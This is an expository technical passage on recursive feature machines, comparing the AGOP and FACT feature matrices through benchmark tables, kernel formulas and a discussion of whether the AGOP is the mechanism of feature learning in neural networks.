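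RFMs allow a more direct test. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran an RFM on the photographs of planes and trucks with a star in the corner. It classified every training photograph correctly from the first round, and its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% as M gave more weight to the star. Here the AGOP certainly caused the change in features, because the algorithm uses it to set M. It remains an open question whether another matrix would have worked as well.

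### Replacing the AGOP with FACT

Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested this by building an RFM around FACT, the formula that the weights satisfy at a stationary point of training with weight decay. The loop is unchanged except that M becomes the symmetric version of FACT, the square root of FACT · FACTᵀ. In a second version, they took a geometric average of the new matrix and the current M to stabilize the updates.

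They repeated the earlier tabular benchmark with the same training and tuning procedure on 120 datasets:

| Method, with a Laplace kernel | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM with FACT | 85.22% |
| RFM with FACT and averaging | 84.99% |
| RFM with the AGOP | 85.10% |
| Fixed kernel | 83.71% |

Learning features with either matrix adds about 1.4 percentage points over the fixed kernel, and the choice of matrix changes the result by about 0.1 points. The advantage therefore does not depend on the AGOP in particular.

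The second test was sparse parity, in which two, three or four of the 50 input coordinates determined the label. The number of examples ranged from 500 with two relevant coordinates to 50,000 with four. After five rounds, both RFMs had learned the task, and their feature matrices were very similar, with nearly all the weight on the relevant coordinates. With four relevant coordinates and only 25,000 examples, the FACT version also showed the sudden improvement seen in neural networks. However, it became unstable if it continued after solving the task, so it had to stop early.

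On addition modulo 61, both versions reached 100% test accuracy after a delay. Their feature matrices had circulant blocks but otherwise differed. This test is less informative than the other two, because even random circulant features are enough to solve the task.

### Why the two matrices behave alike

For kernels of the form k(xᵀMz), Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived formulas that explain the similarity. Let αᵢ be the fitted coefficients, and let D be the n × n matrix with entries k′(x⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀMx⁽ʲ⁾), where k′ is the derivative of k. With one output, the formulas are equivalent to

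FACT · M = Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ Mx⁽ⁱ⁾x⁽ʲ⁾ᵀM

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (D²)ᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ Mx⁽ⁱ⁾x⁽ʲ⁾ᵀM.

The AGOP differs from FACT · M only in containing D²/n in place of D. The first gradient step of a neural network gave the same pattern, with S in one matrix and S² in the other. Dᵢⱼ compares training inputs i and j directly, whereas (D²)ᵢⱼ compares them through their similarities to all the training inputs. If D² is proportional to D, the AGOP is proportional to FACT · M.

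Boix-Adsera and colleagues checked this on modular addition. Across 1,000 pairs of training inputs, a straight line relating the two comparisons accounted for nearly all the variation (R² = 0.987). They measured this in the last round of the FACT version, after the features had formed, so the result does not show that the matrices agree in the rounds where the features emerge.

Two simple kernels show when to expect agreement. With the linear kernel, k′ is always 1 and the two matrices are identical, so results about ordinary linear kernels cannot favour the AGOP over FACT. With the quadratic kernel, and inputs that vary equally in all directions, D compares inputs using M, and D² compares them using M². The two agree in the first round, when M is the identity. Once M gives some directions more weight than others, the AGOP exaggerates the difference, because a ratio of 10 between two eigenvalues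 of M becomes a ratio of 100 in M². They agree again if the nonzero eigenvalues of M end up equal.

### The AGOP update as gradient descent

If FACT comes from the condition that the loss has stopped falling, and the AGOP resembles FACT, then updating M with the AGOP may be a roundabout way of lowering the loss. Gan and Poggio (2024), in *For HyperBFs AGOP is a greedy approximation to gradient descent*, had already proposed this. A HyperBF network, which Tomaso Poggio and Federico Girosi introduced in 1990, resembles a kernel machine with a learnable distance, but it can also move the points with which it compares its inputs. Gan and Poggio learned the distance in two ways and compared the accuracy with that of an RFM:

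| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 46.30% | 96.56% |
| HyperBF, AGOP | 45.78% | 96.88% |
| HyperBF, gradient descent | 46.60% | 97.34% |

The accuracies are within one percentage point of each other on both datasets, but this does not imply that the learned features are similar. The last two rows also differ in more than the update of M, because gradient descent moved the comparison points, which stayed fixed with the AGOP.

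The proof is weaker than the title suggests, because it covers only a layer trained on a single example from zero initial weights, the simplest of the settings in the 2022 preprint. The argument also does not apply to a HyperBF network. There, the gradient with respect to W contains W as a factor, so gradient descent starting from W = 0 would never change W.

The formula for FACT gives the idea a firmer basis with any number of examples. Define

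G = Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ x⁽ⁱ⁾x⁽ʲ⁾ᵀ.

For kernel ridge regression, a short calculation shows that G is, up to a constant, the change in M that lowers the regularised training objective fastest. Since FACT · M = MGM, the FACT version re-weights the current M by a loss gradient. The AGOP version does the same with D²/n in place of D. Both versions can reasonably be called "greedy" because they replace M in one go, whereas gradient descent would take a small step in the direction of G. Boix-Adsera and colleagues similarly conclude that the AGOP-based RFM is also an attempt to minimise the kernel machine's loss plus a penalty on ‖W‖².

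If this is right, networks and RFMs may find similar features because both change their features to reduce the loss. But the formulas apply to kernels that depend on inner products, which excludes the Laplace kernel used for tabular data, and the extension to neural networks is an analogy.

### The dispute over the mechanism

An intuitive way to rank features is to perturb each one slightly and see how much the prediction changes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who proposed the ansatz, argue that networks implement this procedure and that feature learning is strongest when the ansatz holds exactly. Non-zero initial weights break the proportionality and make the features worse. In the extreme case of a random first layer that never changes, the NFM has as many non-zero eigenvalues as the layer's size allows, while the gradient outer product at a single example has only one.

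The best evidence for the causal view is that it led to new methods that work. Recursive feature machines (RFMs) learn features without backpropagation, and their features are much like those in the first layer of networks. A mere description of finished networks need not have yielded such a method. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* describes another case, in which multiplying by the AGOP at each layer produces the collapse. Zhu and colleagues also describe "a mechanism by which one RFM update performs feature learning", since the AGOP of a poor first fit can already contain the relevant directions. For linear RFMs, *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) reports that the first update identifies the subspace on which the task depends, and that errors do not build up in later rounds even though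 every round uses the same data.

All these results concern algorithms that compute an AGOP explicitly. They show that the AGOP is sufficient for learning features, but not whether gradient descent uses it.

The opposing view is that the ansatz describes an empirical regularity with deeper causes. Gradient updates build W from the same vectors that make up K, small initial weights and weight decay balance the layers, and the weights must satisfy FACT at a stationary point. None of these explanations requires the AGOP to be a cause. They also explain why the relation can fail, for instance in networks with unbalanced layers, whereas an account based on the AGOP alone would not predict such failures. Nyström therefore concludes that the alignment depends on the layer and the scale and is not "a universal consequence of training".

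This side's explanations are also incomplete, because outside linear networks they cover mainly the beginning and the end of training. FACT does not yet hold while the features are forming, so it cannot be the mechanism that forms them.

The papers behind the two positions share authors. Beaglehole was a lead author of the 2022 preprint and of the study that traces the ansatz to gradient descent, and Belkin is an author of both the preprint and the FACT paper. The positions differ less on the measurements than on what "mechanism" should mean. The AGOP and FACT both qualify if a mechanism is a procedure that reproduces much of what networks learn. If it is instead the process inside a network that makes its features change, showing that the AGOP qualifies would require training experiments that alter its influence on a layer without also altering how far the layer's weights move.
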